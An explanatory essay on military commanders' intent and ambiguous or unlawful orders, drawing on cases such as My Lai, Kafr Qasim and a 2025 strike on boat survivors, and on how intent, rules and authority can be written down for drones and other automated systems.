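| Attack | Last chance to stop it |
|---|---|
| Explosive charge on the barn | Just before the firing party sets it off |
| Mortar or artillery fire | Just before each round leaves the barrel, so the crew can still hold back the rest |
| Laser-guided bomb | Sometimes a few seconds before impact, if the crew can steer it onto empty ground |
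| Cruise missile | At launch for many types, though operators can redirect some in flight |
| Soldiers storming a house | At any point, though pulling back may cost more lives than going on |

The final check has to come early enough for a message to reach whoever can act on it. If a runner needs ten minutes to reach the mortars, a decision made five minutes before they fire is too late. A commander can give herself more time by choosing a weapon she can call off, or by agreeing on a single code word for "stop" beforehand.

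Repeated checks may let the enemy escape. This is a reasonable concern in a close fight, where a unit under fire already has fresh evidence that the gun in front of it is dangerous and should not have to ask headquarters about it. It matters much less for a planned strike on a building that has stood in the same place for years. Too many alerts are a more serious problem, because tired staff learn to dismiss them. Headquarters should therefore reserve the strictest checks for attacks that could kill many civilians or that depend entirely on a plan made elsewhere. For those attacks, a lack of confirmation should count as a reason to hold fire. Commanders can write this into the order: "Demolish the barn at 05:20 only if battalion confirms after 05:00 that we are using the bridge."

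B Company's commander can wait past 04:30 to attack the house. If she warns the family at 05:10 and fires the first mortar round at 05:20, the neighbouring company has most of an hour to relay an answer. If she hears at 05:15 that the brigade has crossed in the south, she should suspend the fire but not cancel it yet, because ambulances may still be using her bridge, and ask whether anyone else is coming. If the answer is no, she calls off the mortars and has the charges taken out of the barn. If the news of the crossing arrives after the first round has landed, she can still stop the second.

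## When one reading of the order is unlawful

Suppose the neighbouring company relays an answer from the battalion at 05:00: "Ambulances still need your bridge. Nobody comes out of that house." B Company's commander now knows silencing the machine gun still serves a purpose. The message's second sentence could mean she should stop the gunners escaping and detain anyone else who comes out, so that nobody can warn the enemy. It could also mean she should kill everyone inside, including the family in the cellar, which would be murder.

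Misreading an ordinary ambiguous order puts the operation at risk. Here, she could also commit a crime if she takes the order to mean that she should kill the family and acts on it, whether or not the battalion commander meant that.

### The presumption that orders are lawful

Armies want soldiers to obey most orders without checking the law first. The American *Manual for Courts-Martial*, which contains the rules for military trials, therefore lets a court infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. A subordinate disobeys such an order at her own risk. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

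*United States v. Hayes* (NMCCA 2025), a decision of the Navy and Marine Corps appeals court, lists what makes an order lawful. The order must come from someone with the authority to give it and must relate to military duty. American courts also require a specific instruction to do or not do something. If B Company's commander chose a reasonable meaning of "Nobody comes out of that house" that her superior had not intended, a prosecutor would struggle to convict her of disobedience.

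Outright refusal is riskier. In 1995 Michael New, an American Army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a mission in Macedonia because he thought the order was illegal. In *United States v. New*, the trial judge ruled that the mission and the uniform were lawful, and did not let New argue otherwise before the panel, the military equivalent of a jury. The panel convicted him despite his sincere belief.

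American law therefore treats a subordinate's mistakes unequally:

| The order was | If she obeys | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No crime | Disobedience, even if she sincerely thought it unlawful |
| Unlawful, but not obviously so | She has a defence, unless she knew | No crime |
| Clearly unlawful | No defence | No crime, and she had a duty to refuse |

This pushes a subordinate who is in doubt towards obedience. The pressure is weaker when the order also has a lawful meaning, because she can act on that meaning without refusing the order.

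### Superior orders as a defence

*Guilty of Obedience* (2026) distinguishes three ways the law can treat someone who commits a crime under orders. The law can blame only the superior, hold the subordinate fully responsible regardless of the order, or excuse the subordinate on certain conditions. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders, took the second approach, under which orders could reduce a defendant's sentence but were not a defence.

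Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, allows obedience to orders as a defence only if the subordinate was legally obliged to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence matters mainly for war crimes. The United States has not joined the court.

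The American rule is similar. The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces (2010) set it out in the case of an Army dog handler convicted of abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. Obedience to orders is a defence unless the accused knew that the orders were unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Once the evidence raises the defence, the prosecution has to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

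*Fulfilment of duty and unlawful order* (2026) quotes the Italian military code's definition of obedience as the "prompt, respectful and loyal execution" of orders. Italian regulations require a soldier who thinks an order breaks the rules to tell the superior why, then carry out the order if the superior confirms it. But if carrying it out would manifestly be a crime, the code requires the soldier to refuse and to inform superiors as soon as possible.

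The best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order comes from an Israeli case in which the order was unclear. On 29 October 1956 Israeli border police imposed a curfew on several Arab villages with about half an hour's notice, while many villagers were still working in the fields. A battalion commander, Shmuel Melinki, testified that he had asked his brigade commander what would happen to people who came home late. He said the reply was an Arabic phrase meaning "God have mercy on him". Melinki took this as an order to shoot, and his men killed nearly fifty people at Kafr Qasim. The brigade commander denied that he had meant this. Most officers in the neighbouring villages let latecomers go home.

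The trial judge, Benjamin Halevy, convicted Melinki and several of his men. He wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a black flag flying over it, so anyone can see it is criminal without a lawyer's help. Melinki had passed on a criminal interpretation of a remark when he could have asked another question to clarify it.

### My Lai

On 16 March 1968 an American company under Captain Ernest Medina entered the Vietnamese hamlet of My Lai. Intelligence officers had told Medina that an enemy battalion would be there and that the civilians would have left for market. The soldiers found almost only unarmed villagers and killed hundreds of them. The U.S. Army counted 347 dead, and the Vietnamese memorial lists 504.

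Medina had briefed the company the evening before. He agreed that he had told his men to burn the houses and kill the livestock, but testified that when someone asked about women and children, he said not to kill them and to use common sense. Lieutenant William Calley, who led one of the platoons, testified that Medina had said to kill everyone. According to Calley, when a soldier asked whether this included women and children, Medina answered that it meant everything. Other soldiers at the briefing disagreed about what Medina said. Calley also claimed that Medina had told him by radio during the operation to get rid of the villagers who were slowing him down, which Medina denied.

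Calley's own orders to his men were unclear at first. Two soldiers, Paul Meadlo and Dennis Conti, were guarding a group of villagers when Calley told them to "take care of" the people and walked away, so they kept guarding them. Calley came back and asked why the villagers were still alive. The soldiers explained that they had thought he meant to watch them, and he said he wanted them dead. Meadlo joined him in shooting them. Conti did not, and several other soldiers refused to shoot villagers that day.

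In March 1971 a court-martial convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 people. Before the verdict, the judge told the panel that an order to kill unresisting people in American hands would be illegal, whoever gave it. The panel had to decide whether Calley knew this, or whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known.

On appeal, Calley's lawyers argued that this standard demanded too much of the least able soldiers. They wanted a test based on "the commonest understanding", under which an order would count as unlawful only if even those soldiers could see that it was. The Court of Military Appeals upheld the conviction in 1973 because an order to kill infants and unarmed captives would be unlawful under either test. One of the three judges dissented, favoring the more lenient standard.

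The courts did not need to establish exactly what Medina had said, because even the most damaging version of his words would not have excused Calley. A separate court-martial acquitted Medina in September 1971. Calley, the only soldier convicted for the massacre, received a life sentence, but the Army reduced it in stages to ten years and paroled him in 1974, after he had spent most of his sentence confined to his own quarters.

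### Why intent and necessity do not help

A commander can delegate only the authority she has, and no commander has the authority to order a murder, so no statement of her intent, however broad, can permit subordinates to commit one. "Destroy the enemy" could not authorise Calley to kill captives, even if he honestly thought Medina wanted them dead.

Normally, the better a subordinate knows her commander, the better she can guess what he wants from an unclear order. But if he hates the local villagers, this knowledge may lead her to the criminal reading, and she may well be right about what he meant. In *Brief Overview of the Law of War for DoD Personnel*, Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, said that nobody should understand an order as implicitly authorising a violation where other interpretations are "reasonably available". She therefore has to ask whether the order can reasonably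 be read as lawful, and can ignore whether her commander secretly hoped for something else.

Military necessity is not a defense either, since courts have rejected Kriegsraison, the doctrine that necessity can override the laws of war. In a case cited in *Law of Armed Conflict*, an American military commission in 1945 tried Günther Thiele, a German lieutenant, and Georg Steinert, a soldier. While his unit was hiding from American troops, Thiele ordered the killing of a prisoner who could have given them away, and Steinert carried out the order. The commission rejected the plea of necessity and convicted both men.

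### What the subordinate should do

B Company's commander should start with the lawful reading, if the words allow one. "Nobody comes out of that house" can easily mean "let nobody get away". Her soldiers can detain whoever leaves after the warning, and shoot only people who are fighting. Reading the order this way also helps guard against superiors who hint at crimes instead of ordering them, because they must then either say what they want or drop it.

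She should then tell the battalion how she understands the message: "I will detain anyone who comes out and fire only on those who resist. Confirm." If she only asked what the message meant, she might get another hint. Ney also advises service members to consult the command's legal adviser when appropriate, although she may not be able to reach one from a riverbank at five in the morning.

If the answer leaves her uneasy, she should name the fact that troubles her, such as the family in the cellar. The battalion commander may not know about them, or may know that they have already left. His reply can settle a factual doubt like this, but repeating the order cannot make a crime lawful. If she knows an order is illegal, American law gives her no defence for obeying it, even if another officer would not have noticed the illegality.

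If he replies that he wants everyone in the house dead, she must refuse, and she should say so plainly so that he does not count on her compliance or give the task to someone who knows less. She still has to secure the bridge, because the lawful parts of her order remain in force.

She must also report it. Under the American rules that Ney summarises, a commander needs only credible information that merits a review, not proof that a violation occurred. If the battalion commander is the problem, she can go to brigade, a military lawyer or an inspector general. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot at My Lai, landed between American soldiers and a group of villagers, got the villagers out, and complained to his superiors. His report helped to stop the killing that day.

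### The second strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025, American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that they suspected of carrying drugs. Two of the eleven people on board survived the first strike. The next strike came 41 minutes later, according to Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers*. Reuters' sources, cited in TRT World's *Secret US strike footage shows suspected drug boat survivors killed*, said the two men were unarmed, had no communications equipment, and had been trying to turn the severed bow upright. Three more munitions hit the wreckage and killed them.

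The Washington Post reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given a spoken order to kill everyone on board. Avaz's *Novi detalji o američkom napadu na brod na Karibima* cites CNN's sources as saying he gave the instruction before the operation began. Hegseth called the Post's report "fake news". Admiral Frank Bradley, who ordered the second strike, briefed lawmakers privately in December 2025. Leading members of both parties said afterward that Bradley had denied receiving such an order.

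Even if the reports are right, the instruction was ambiguous before the attack. It could have meant "use enough force to destroy the boat and its crew", which would be lawful against enemy fighters in a war, or "leave no survivors", which is illegal in any war. Once the first strike had put two men in the water, an order about the crew of a working boat no longer matched the situation.

The official explanations focus on the boat. Castanet's *Pentagon knew boat attack left survivors but still launched a follow-on strike* cites AP's sources as saying that the Pentagon knew about the survivors and that the stated reason for striking again was to sink the vessel. Hegseth said he had not seen survivors, blamed the "fog of war", and said he had not stayed to watch the rest. Bradley judged that cocaine was keeping the wreckage afloat and that someone might recover it. He first consulted his command's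 top lawyer, Colonel Cara Hamaguchi, according to *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025).

The law of war protects shipwrecked people as long as they commit no hostile act and, under Additional Protocol I, do not try to escape. The Pentagon's manual lists an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a "clearly illegal" order. After seeing the video, Republican Senator Tom Cotton said the men were trying to right the boat so they could "stay in the fight". Others who watched it saw them waving, perhaps for help. Just Security argues that righting a wreck without an engine is not a hostile act, and that almost any survivor might drift to safety and later return to fighting.

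Bradley's claim that he was aiming at the drugs is harder to dismiss, because attackers may sometimes destroy a military objective knowing that protected people will die. But cocaine is a military objective only if there is a war that it helps sustain. Even then, the attackers had to take feasible precautions, and Just Security suggests they could have dropped a raft and let the men get clear. In 1945 a British military court tried Heinz-Wilhelm Eck, a German submarine captain whose crew had fired on rafts and wreckage from the steamer *Peleus*. Eck said he needed to remove traces of the sinking. The court rejected this defense and convicted him, along with subordinates who pleaded that they had followed his orders.

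Whether a war existed at all is in dispute. President Donald Trump says the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels, and the Justice Department argued in a classified opinion that he could authorise lethal strikes on 24 groups in self-defence. UN experts Saul, Tidball-Binz and colleagues (2026) reply in *United States* that there is no armed conflict because there is "no military combat between two sides". Opinio Juris' *War on Drugs at Sea* (2026) reaches the same conclusion because the available evidence does not show sustained fighting with an organised armed group. Most of the legal opinion in these sources is against the government on this point, and repeated attacks by one side are weak evidence of a war.

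The second strike is very hard to justify whether or not there was a war. If there was a war, the survivors were still protected as shipwrecked. If there was no war, human rights law applied, and the first strike was also unlawful unless the people on board posed an imminent threat to life. A drone operator could not easily have determined whether the country was at war, but could see two men clinging to wreckage.

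Official bodies have since reached opposite conclusions about the wider campaign. A Pentagon report in August 2026 claimed that the boat strikes had killed no civilians. Officials quoted in *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) called this "sickening" and a "joke". In *Killing “narco-terrorists” at sea*, Saul (2026) counted 68 boats and at least 223 deaths in a year and found "serial extrajudicial killings". Truthout's *UN Report Finds US Boat Strikes Violate International Law* adds that he saw reasonable grounds to call them crimes against humanity. His findings do not bind any court, but if one applying the Rome Statute agreed, Article 33 would rule out obedience as a defence for everyone involved.

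In November 2026 the House of Representatives voted 211 to 204 to send articles of impeachment against Hegseth to a committee, which blocked them for the time being. The vote did not decide any legal question. CBS News' *U.S. military blows up alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean Sea* put the death toll at at least 246 by early December and described two lawsuits, but both concern other strikes.

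### Osiel's case against the manifest-illegality test

The legal scholar Mark Osiel thinks the law is too lenient if it excuses soldiers for obeying any order whose illegality is not immediately obvious. In *Obeying Orders*, Osiel (1998) identifies three things that make illegality manifest: irregular procedure, moral gravity and a clear legal prohibition. He argues that these criteria often conflict, and that they cover some orders they should not and miss others they should.

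The second strike shows that an order can come through a procedure that looks regular and still require a grave act that the manual clearly prohibits. An admiral gave the order after speaking to a lawyer, and someone further down the chain of command could have taken the lawyer's involvement as a sign that the order must be lawful.

The test also gives soldiers little reason to think about orders that are wrong in less obvious ways, such as an attack that will kill too many civilians for a small advantage. Osiel would ask whether a soldier's mistake about the law was reasonable in the circumstances. A soldier who had an hour to think and could call a lawyer would then be held to a higher standard than one under fire. Osiel puts more faith in training than in prosecution, and in *Obeying Orders* he recommends realistic exercises in which lawyers play a larger part and soldiers learn to treat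 restraint as a matter of martial honour.

Defenders of military discipline answer that an army cannot work unless soldiers obey promptly. *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful order* attributes the proper and swift running of a military organisation to binding orders and prompt obedience. A soldier who has to judge whether each order is reasonable may hesitate when hesitation gets people killed, and a simple rule is easier to remember when she is frightened. This is a good argument for a narrow test in a firefight. It is much weaker when commanders have 41 minutes, and it is hard to reconcile with mission command, under which junior officers are already expected to judge when an order no longer makes sense.

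In *The Dilemma of the Superior Orders Defence* (2007), the law professor Martha Minow doubts that narrowing the defence would prevent many crimes. She draws on psychological research into obedience and conformity to argue that ordinary soldiers are badly placed to stop an atrocity. She expects small gains from training, and would do more to eliminate bad orders and build legal analysis into platoon command. My Lai partly supports her argument, since several soldiers refused to shoot but did not stop Calley.

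A stricter rule for soldiers who obey would also be unfair unless the rule for those who refuse became more lenient. Under current American law, a soldier who reasonably but wrongly thinks an order is illegal can go to prison for refusing it. If she could also go to prison for obeying an order that a reasonable soldier would have questioned, she would risk prison either way. Osiel's standard would be easier to defend if an honest and reasonable mistake excused her in both cases.

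## Writing intent down for an automated system

B Company's commander could understand "Nobody comes out of that house" because she already knew that soldiers may detain people but may not murder them. A drone lacks that background unless someone builds it in, so if she wants one to watch the house, she and its designers have to supply whatever it needs to interpret the task.

### What the instructions have to contain

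A soldier can often manage with a task and a reason for it, but a machine needs the purpose in a form that software can check. A drone cannot use "Keep the crossing safe" until someone defines an unsafe crossing, for example as one with an armed person within 50 metres of the bridge supports.

The instructions should separate the machine's own tasks from the key tasks, which belong to the whole force. Otherwise, a drone given the brigade's key tasks might leave the bridge it was assigned to and go to watch a road junction instead.

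Two tasks will sometimes need the same camera or the last of the battery, so whoever writes the intent has to rank them and state how much of one to give up for the other. Soldiers seem comfortable with such trade-offs, as Holder reports that they easily relate to choices such as whether to stay in contact with the enemy or rescue a comrade.

The author also has to list forbidden acts, because software that searches for the fastest route will evaluate any route nobody has ruled out. The instructions specify where and for how long the machine may act on them.

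Each assumption needs a note of when somebody last confirmed it and who can check it. A drone's camera can show whether a bridge is standing, but not whether the brigade still wants to cross it.

The instructions should name the people who may change each field and explain how the machine can authenticate them. Different people may control different fields. For example, a commander might let a neighbouring company change the search area but not lift a ban on firing.

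### What soldiers already know

Holder ranks instructions to robots by how much the robot has to work out. "Carry this object from point A to point B" takes little more than a map and a route. To go behind a parked car, a robot has to identify the right car and whose point of view "behind" refers to. To go somewhere undetected, it has to relate buildings and open ground to what an enemy could see. To check a route before the unit leaves, it has to work out what counts as a threat, where to look and how certain it must be that an alley is clear. Harder still, it may have to recognize that the situation has changed and drop its task for a more important one, such as helping a casualty.

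Soldiers do all this without a separate instruction for each part. For instance, an order need not tell them to help casualties, because they already know to. In 2017, Holder did not expect robots to use much of this unstated knowledge soon, and suggested turning the essential parts into rules.

Some parts of a commander's intent are hard to turn into rules. Holder describes a machine-readable format for intent that Gustavsson and colleagues designed in 2008. It included "expressives", which describe the commander's style, such as appetite for risk and willingness to use force. One example was a Nordic battle group's preference for low violence, which troops from other countries might not share. A commander could enter "low violence" in a drone's instructions, but someone would still have to work out how that should change what the drone does.

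Matei and Reed (2025) write in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* that mission command requires its decision-makers to share an ethos and tactical frameworks. They want detailed information to flow up from the field and short, intent-based orders to flow down. A machine without that shared background needs a longer order, and Holder warns that preparing a robot could take enough work to defeat the purpose of having one.

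A longer form does not replace conversation, either. An officer who fills in a drone's instructions alone has nobody to question her about details she may have missed, such as whether the house has a back door. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control*, McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) suggest that some command habits that look inefficient, such as repetition and rephrasing, help a headquarters reach a common understanding. They complain that attempts to add new technology often replace these habits.

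### Falling back on preset tasks

Most drones need a radio link to a human operator, and an enemy can jam it. In an article for the Modern War Institute, Matthew Corbett, an American intelligence officer, proposes that drones carry key tasks and an end state to fall back on when the link is jammed.

He imagines a unit looking for enemy equipment to attack with artillery. Before launch, its soldiers load a drone with a list of targets in order of importance and the areas where they expect to find them. When jamming cuts the link, the drone visits the areas in sequence and compares what its camera detects with the list. If it also loses satellite navigation, it navigates using motion sensors and a map it builds of its surroundings. It estimates the coordinates of any match, then flies back towards its operator until the link returns and it can report. The operator can then send it out again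 with the same intent or a new one.

Corbett argues that key tasks are the easiest part of intent to translate into machine inputs. He is probably right, but soldiers use key tasks to check an improvised action when the plan has failed. His drone switches to a second plan instead of improvising, and if the enemy has moved its equipment elsewhere, it will search the empty areas one after another. Corbett criticises existing autonomous systems for depending on rigid mission plans, but his own proposal only partly avoids this problem.

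A match also shows only that the software gave an object the same label as something on the list. The artillery may fire at the coordinates Corbett's drone reports, though the drone itself does not fire. He thinks the necessary technologies exist separately, but no single military drone combined them when he wrote.

### Combining rules, intent and authority

A drone can have a clear purpose and still act wrongly if it lacks the rules that apply or the authority to act. McDermott and Folds (2022) argue in *Construal level theory in the design of informational systems* that purpose, rules and authority usually reach people separately, and that this is a common cause of failure. They propose a language called RECITAL ("Rules of Engagement, Commander's Intent, and Transfer of Authority Language") to combine all three.

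The paper uses a car to illustrate the three parts: authority, intent and rules. A driver transfers authority to the car when she lets it change lanes without her confirmation. Her choice of settings expresses her intent, and the manual supplies the rules.

For military operations, the software would present the same mission at six levels of detail, from a ten-second summary to complete logs. An operator could begin with the summary and ask for more detail when something went wrong. The software would also alert people and machines to information that affected their tasks.

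The main example is an experimental drone that clears sea mines near Iran. One ship borrows it from another, so its new operators have to learn its limits quickly. The drone finds a mine close to a zone it must not enter, but its maps are too coarse to show which side of the boundary the mine is on. It destroys the mine. More accurate satellite data, which neither the drone nor its operators consulted, shows that the mine was inside the zone, and an international incident follows.

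With RECITAL, the operators would receive an alert, and the drone would hand control back to them for that part of the mission. This is a sensible remedy, and a simple version would not need the satellite data. The drone could refer the decision to a person whenever the mine's distance from the boundary was smaller than the possible error in its position.

The example has another problem, which McDermott and Folds do not discuss. The rules forbid drone reconnaissance below 10,000 feet within ten nautical miles of the Iranian coast. The borrowing ship's own drone has to fly at 2,000 feet or lower to detect mines, and one corner of the search area is only nine and a half miles from an Iranian island. The drone apparently could not search that corner without breaking the rules. These three facts appear together only at the fifth level of detail, so an operator who stopped at the summary would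 miss the conflict.

RECITAL would therefore depend on software that could detect such conflicts unprompted. McDermott and Folds model that software as a single "black box" and call their research "highly conceptual".

### Delegating within limits

Diplomats and researchers often argue that weapons need "meaningful human control", which usually means that a person can supervise them and step in. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) think this standard requires too much supervision for a war in which an enemy can cut communications. They propose that the commander set the purpose and limits, the machine choose the method, and the commander remain accountable for the result.

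They illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that evacuates an unconscious soldier. The commander describes the mission aloud, and the vehicle offers three routes. She chooses the partly hidden one and tells it to put concealment before speed. If leaving the route will add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify her "with a recommendation". The vehicle then briefs the plan back to her.

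Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down, which adds 2–3% to the journey. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it was not delivered, and takes the detour. The commander receives the news partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, but the order was ambiguous. They call the 5% an "allowable limit", although the commander only told the vehicle to notify her and recommend something. She didn't say whether it had to wait for her answer. A precise number can make an instruction look complete even when nobody has decided what should happen once the machine reaches that number.

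They use the story to revise Robert Bunker's 2020 assessment of which principles of mission command apply to machines:

| Can a machine do this? | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accept risk | Yes | Yes |
| Work from a mission order | Partly | Yes |
| Act on the commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Use disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, inside set limits |
| Share an understanding of the mission | Partly | Yes, in a functional sense |
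| Take part in mutual trust | No | No |

A story is weak support for the four higher ratings, because its writers decided what the vehicle could do. Hepworth and colleagues admit that a real version would need a way to encode intent and constraints for a machine. They also say that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined" in current research, which makes a "yes" for shared understanding hard to justify. The rating for risk is questionable too. A vehicle can estimate the chance that its passenger will die on each route, but the commander accepts that chance and answers for it.

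They also warn that people may read too much into a machine's behaviour. If a supply vehicle kept following the platoon sergeant, soldiers might think it had grown attached to him, when a software quirk was making it favour familiar data. They might then give the vehicle shorter orders than it needed.

### Authorising actions in advance

Some systems act too quickly for a person to intervene, and others do so little for weeks that nobody can keep paying attention. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders use an "advance control directive" to authorise beforehand what such systems may do. Devitt models it on the medical directives in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

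A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would watch simulations that slowed fast systems down and speeded slow ones up, so that people could follow each decision. Devitt's provisional list of contents covers:

- the machine's capabilities
- the conditions it can work in
- the missions it may carry out
- the legal framework
- the commander's goals and attitude to risk
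- who is responsible for what
- safety procedures
- the recovery of damaged equipment
- the records the machine must keep

The process would make commanders think about what a machine should leave undone. Devitt asks, for example, whether an unmanned vessel should reveal its position to help people on a stranded boat. She also argues that a commander who received only part of the relevant information could not be morally responsible for the directive, just as a patient's directive is less valid if doctors misled the patient. Her list has no separate entry for who may withdraw the directive or for the assumptions that must hold for it to stay in force.

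| Approach | What people put in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corbett's fallback tasks | Ranked targets, search areas, key tasks and end state | A search and a report despite jamming | The drone keeps to its list when the purpose requires something else |
| RECITAL | Orders, purpose, rules and authority | Information at different levels of detail, alerts and handovers | The software that finds relevant information is only a concept |
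| Meaningful human command | Spoken intent, limits and reporting rules | Options, a back-brief and independent action within the limits | Its main support is a fictional example |
| Advance control directives | Authorised missions, legal limits, goals and attitude to risk | Actions approved beforehand and a record of them | The commander may no longer want what she approved |

### When the author would now want something else

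Medical directives have the same weakness. Devitt accepts that they have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but cites extensive evidence that they often do not affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly near the end of life, and doctors cannot discuss every combination of illness and treatment with them beforehand. A patient who refused a ventilator in writing may have been thinking of permanent dependence, and might have accepted one for three days to survive pneumonia.

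A commander can make the same mistake. At midnight she might forbid a drone from flying over a village because it could draw fire onto the people there. If her own mortars are about to fire into the village at five in the morning, she might badly want the drone overhead to look for civilians. The directive still reflects what she wanted at midnight, so a good subordinate would try to work out what she wants now.

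Devitt replies that machines are not people, and that commanders can limit them to functions that can be planned for. She adds that a machine will not change its mind or depart from the actions it is authorized to take. This helps with the fear that a machine will do something nobody approved, but not when a commander's wishes have changed, because a machine that follows her old directive perfectly will also repeat the mistake in it.

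Patients who cannot speak often have a relative who can interpret their advance directive. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in 2006 and found that stand-ins predicted patients' wishes correctly only 68% of the time. But a relative can still notice that the form doesn't fit the situation and raise this with a doctor. A drone out of contact has no such check unless its designers build one in.

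Unlike patients who can no longer decide, commanders can revise the directive before launch and whenever the link works. Directives that cover a shorter period also help, since less is likely to change in forty minutes than in a month. A commander can also record the reason for a ban and what would end it: "Do not fly over the village, because this could draw fire onto it. This ban ends if we warn the residents to leave." Software can then handle that exception, but not one the commander failed to foresee.

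The medical comparison is limited because a patient's directive mostly affects her own body, while a commander's may kill people who never agreed to it. A commander's directive has to satisfy the law even when it perfectly matches the commander's current wishes.

### Language models as readers of intent

In an article published about three weeks before ChatGPT's release in 2022, McDermott and Folds wrote that giving orders to machines in ordinary prose would require language processing "far in excess of what is currently available". Language models such as ChatGPT can now turn a paragraph of intent into a list of tasks and restrictions within seconds, though the list may not match what the commander meant. Corbett also thinks software can extract tasks from written intent, but he notes that little of the research concerns military orders.

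McDowell and colleagues imagine staff officers planning with software. The officers would state an objective, compare several draft plans and correct them in ordinary language, for instance by asking for an approach from the other side to avoid being seen. McDowell and colleagues cite, as an early step, a planning system by Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich that uses a language model. In 2024 Goecks and Waytowich tested it in a military version of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, against software that had learned by trial and error, and reported that the language model produced sound plans faster.

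A good result in a game shows that a plan can work there, but not that the software could tell what a commander would want after the plan had failed. Researchers could test for that ability by repeating Shattuck's study with a language model in place of the company commanders.

The officers' 53% match rate gives a rough human baseline, but researchers would need far more than 32 episodes to compare a model with it. They would need about 125 independent episodes each for the model and the officers to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 70% match rate from a 53% one. The test should also include situations in which the right response is to ask, since a model that always produces a plan could otherwise score well.

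A back-brief from a language model is weaker evidence of understanding than one from an officer, because the model may paraphrase the intent well and still generate a task list that contradicts it. It is therefore safer to have the model draft the drone's task list before launch and a person approve it, so that someone has a chance to catch a misreading. The drone then works from the approved list.

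### A drone to watch the house

At 05:05 the neighbouring company lends B Company a small drone with a heat-sensing camera. The drone is unarmed, so it falls outside the weapon rules in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. B Company's soldiers can see the front of the stone house but not the back. Their commander plans to warn the family by loudspeaker at 05:10, then fire the mortars at the house and demolish the barn at 05:20. She has no time to write instructions from scratch, so she fills in a form the battalion prepared earlier.

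| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Let the ambulances use the bridge, and keep the villagers safe |
| Company's key tasks, for reference only | Silence the machine gun; deny the enemy the barn; keep the bridge open |
| Drone's tasks | 1. Count and report people leaving by the back of the house. 2. Report armed people approaching the barn. 3. Report armed people within 50 metres of the bridge supports |
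| Priorities | Follow the order above; keep enough battery to return |
| Forbidden acts | Do not send target coordinates to the mortars; do not fly below 60 metres |
| Area | Within 300 metres of the eastern end of the bridge |
| Duration | 05:08 to 05:40 |
| Assumptions | Ambulances are coming: battalion confirmed at 05:00, drone cannot check. Family is in the cellar: sentry confirmed at 04:50, drone can check only if they leave |
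| Who may change this | The company commander or her deputy, using the current code; the neighbouring company may relay changes but not make them |

At 05:17 five people climb out of a hatch behind the house. The drone reports, "Five people out. No weapons seen." They run to the barn, the nearest shelter.

The drone sends no second report because its instructions for the barn cover only armed people. The commander had enemy soldiers with explosives in mind when she filled in that line. The drone goes back to watching the hatch, and she takes its message as good news. Her soldiers with the detonator cannot see the side of the barn where the family went in. Unless somebody asks where the five people are, the explosion at 05:20 will kill the family she has just warned.

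The drone has followed every instruction. The form includes "Keep the villagers safe", but no task applies it to the barn. The commander had noted elsewhere that the demolition depended on the barn being empty, but nobody added this to the drone's assumptions. A soldier watching the same pictures would almost certainly have shouted a warning.

She could close this gap by having the drone report anyone who enters a building she plans to attack. To find other gaps, the battalion could test the form with "what if" questions, as a commander does with a subordinate after a back-brief. For example, it could ask what the drone would report if the family hid in the barn, or if the machine-gunner came out with his hands up. The battalion has to do this before the operation, because a company commander with three minutes before launch will probably fill in the blanks and trust the rest of the form.

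## What an automated system should do when intent is unclear or has lapsed

A machine's instructions may not cover a situation, just as B Company's did not cover unarmed people in the barn. The machine then does what its designers chose before the operation, which may be to continue, hold, return, ask or stop.

### When each response is safest

| Response | Usually safest when | Can do harm when |
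|---|---|---|
| Continue with the task | A person chose the task recently and others are relying on it | The task involves force and the facts may have changed |
| Hold nearby without using force | A message or a better view will probably come soon | The battery is low, or a threat is already on its way |
| Return towards the operators | They need its information, or the link may work closer to them | It leads the enemy to them or abandons someone |
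| Ask and wait for an answer | The link works and the person knows more than the machine can detect | The answer will come too late or rest on old information |
| Stop the task | The task is to destroy something that can safely be left alone | People depend on the machine for protection or transport |

Continuing an attack without a communications link is easiest to defend when a person has already picked the target and it is unlikely to change. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could carry on to the target after losing the radio signal. The targets were parked bombers, which were unlikely to change in a few seconds.

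A person can quickly stop being a lawful target. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link. The manufacturer disputes that the drones worked autonomously there. If they did, they could have hit legally protected soldiers who had surrendered or been wounded since the link was lost.

"Stop" can mean several things, and some of them are dangerous. A drone that cuts its motors in flight falls on whoever is below. A driverless lorry that halts in the middle of a bridge blocks any ambulances behind it, and a casualty may die if the robot vehicle carrying him waits by the road for instructions. An air-defence battery that shuts down cannot intercept incoming missiles. Designers should therefore specify separately when a machine stops using force, when it stops moving and when it switches off.

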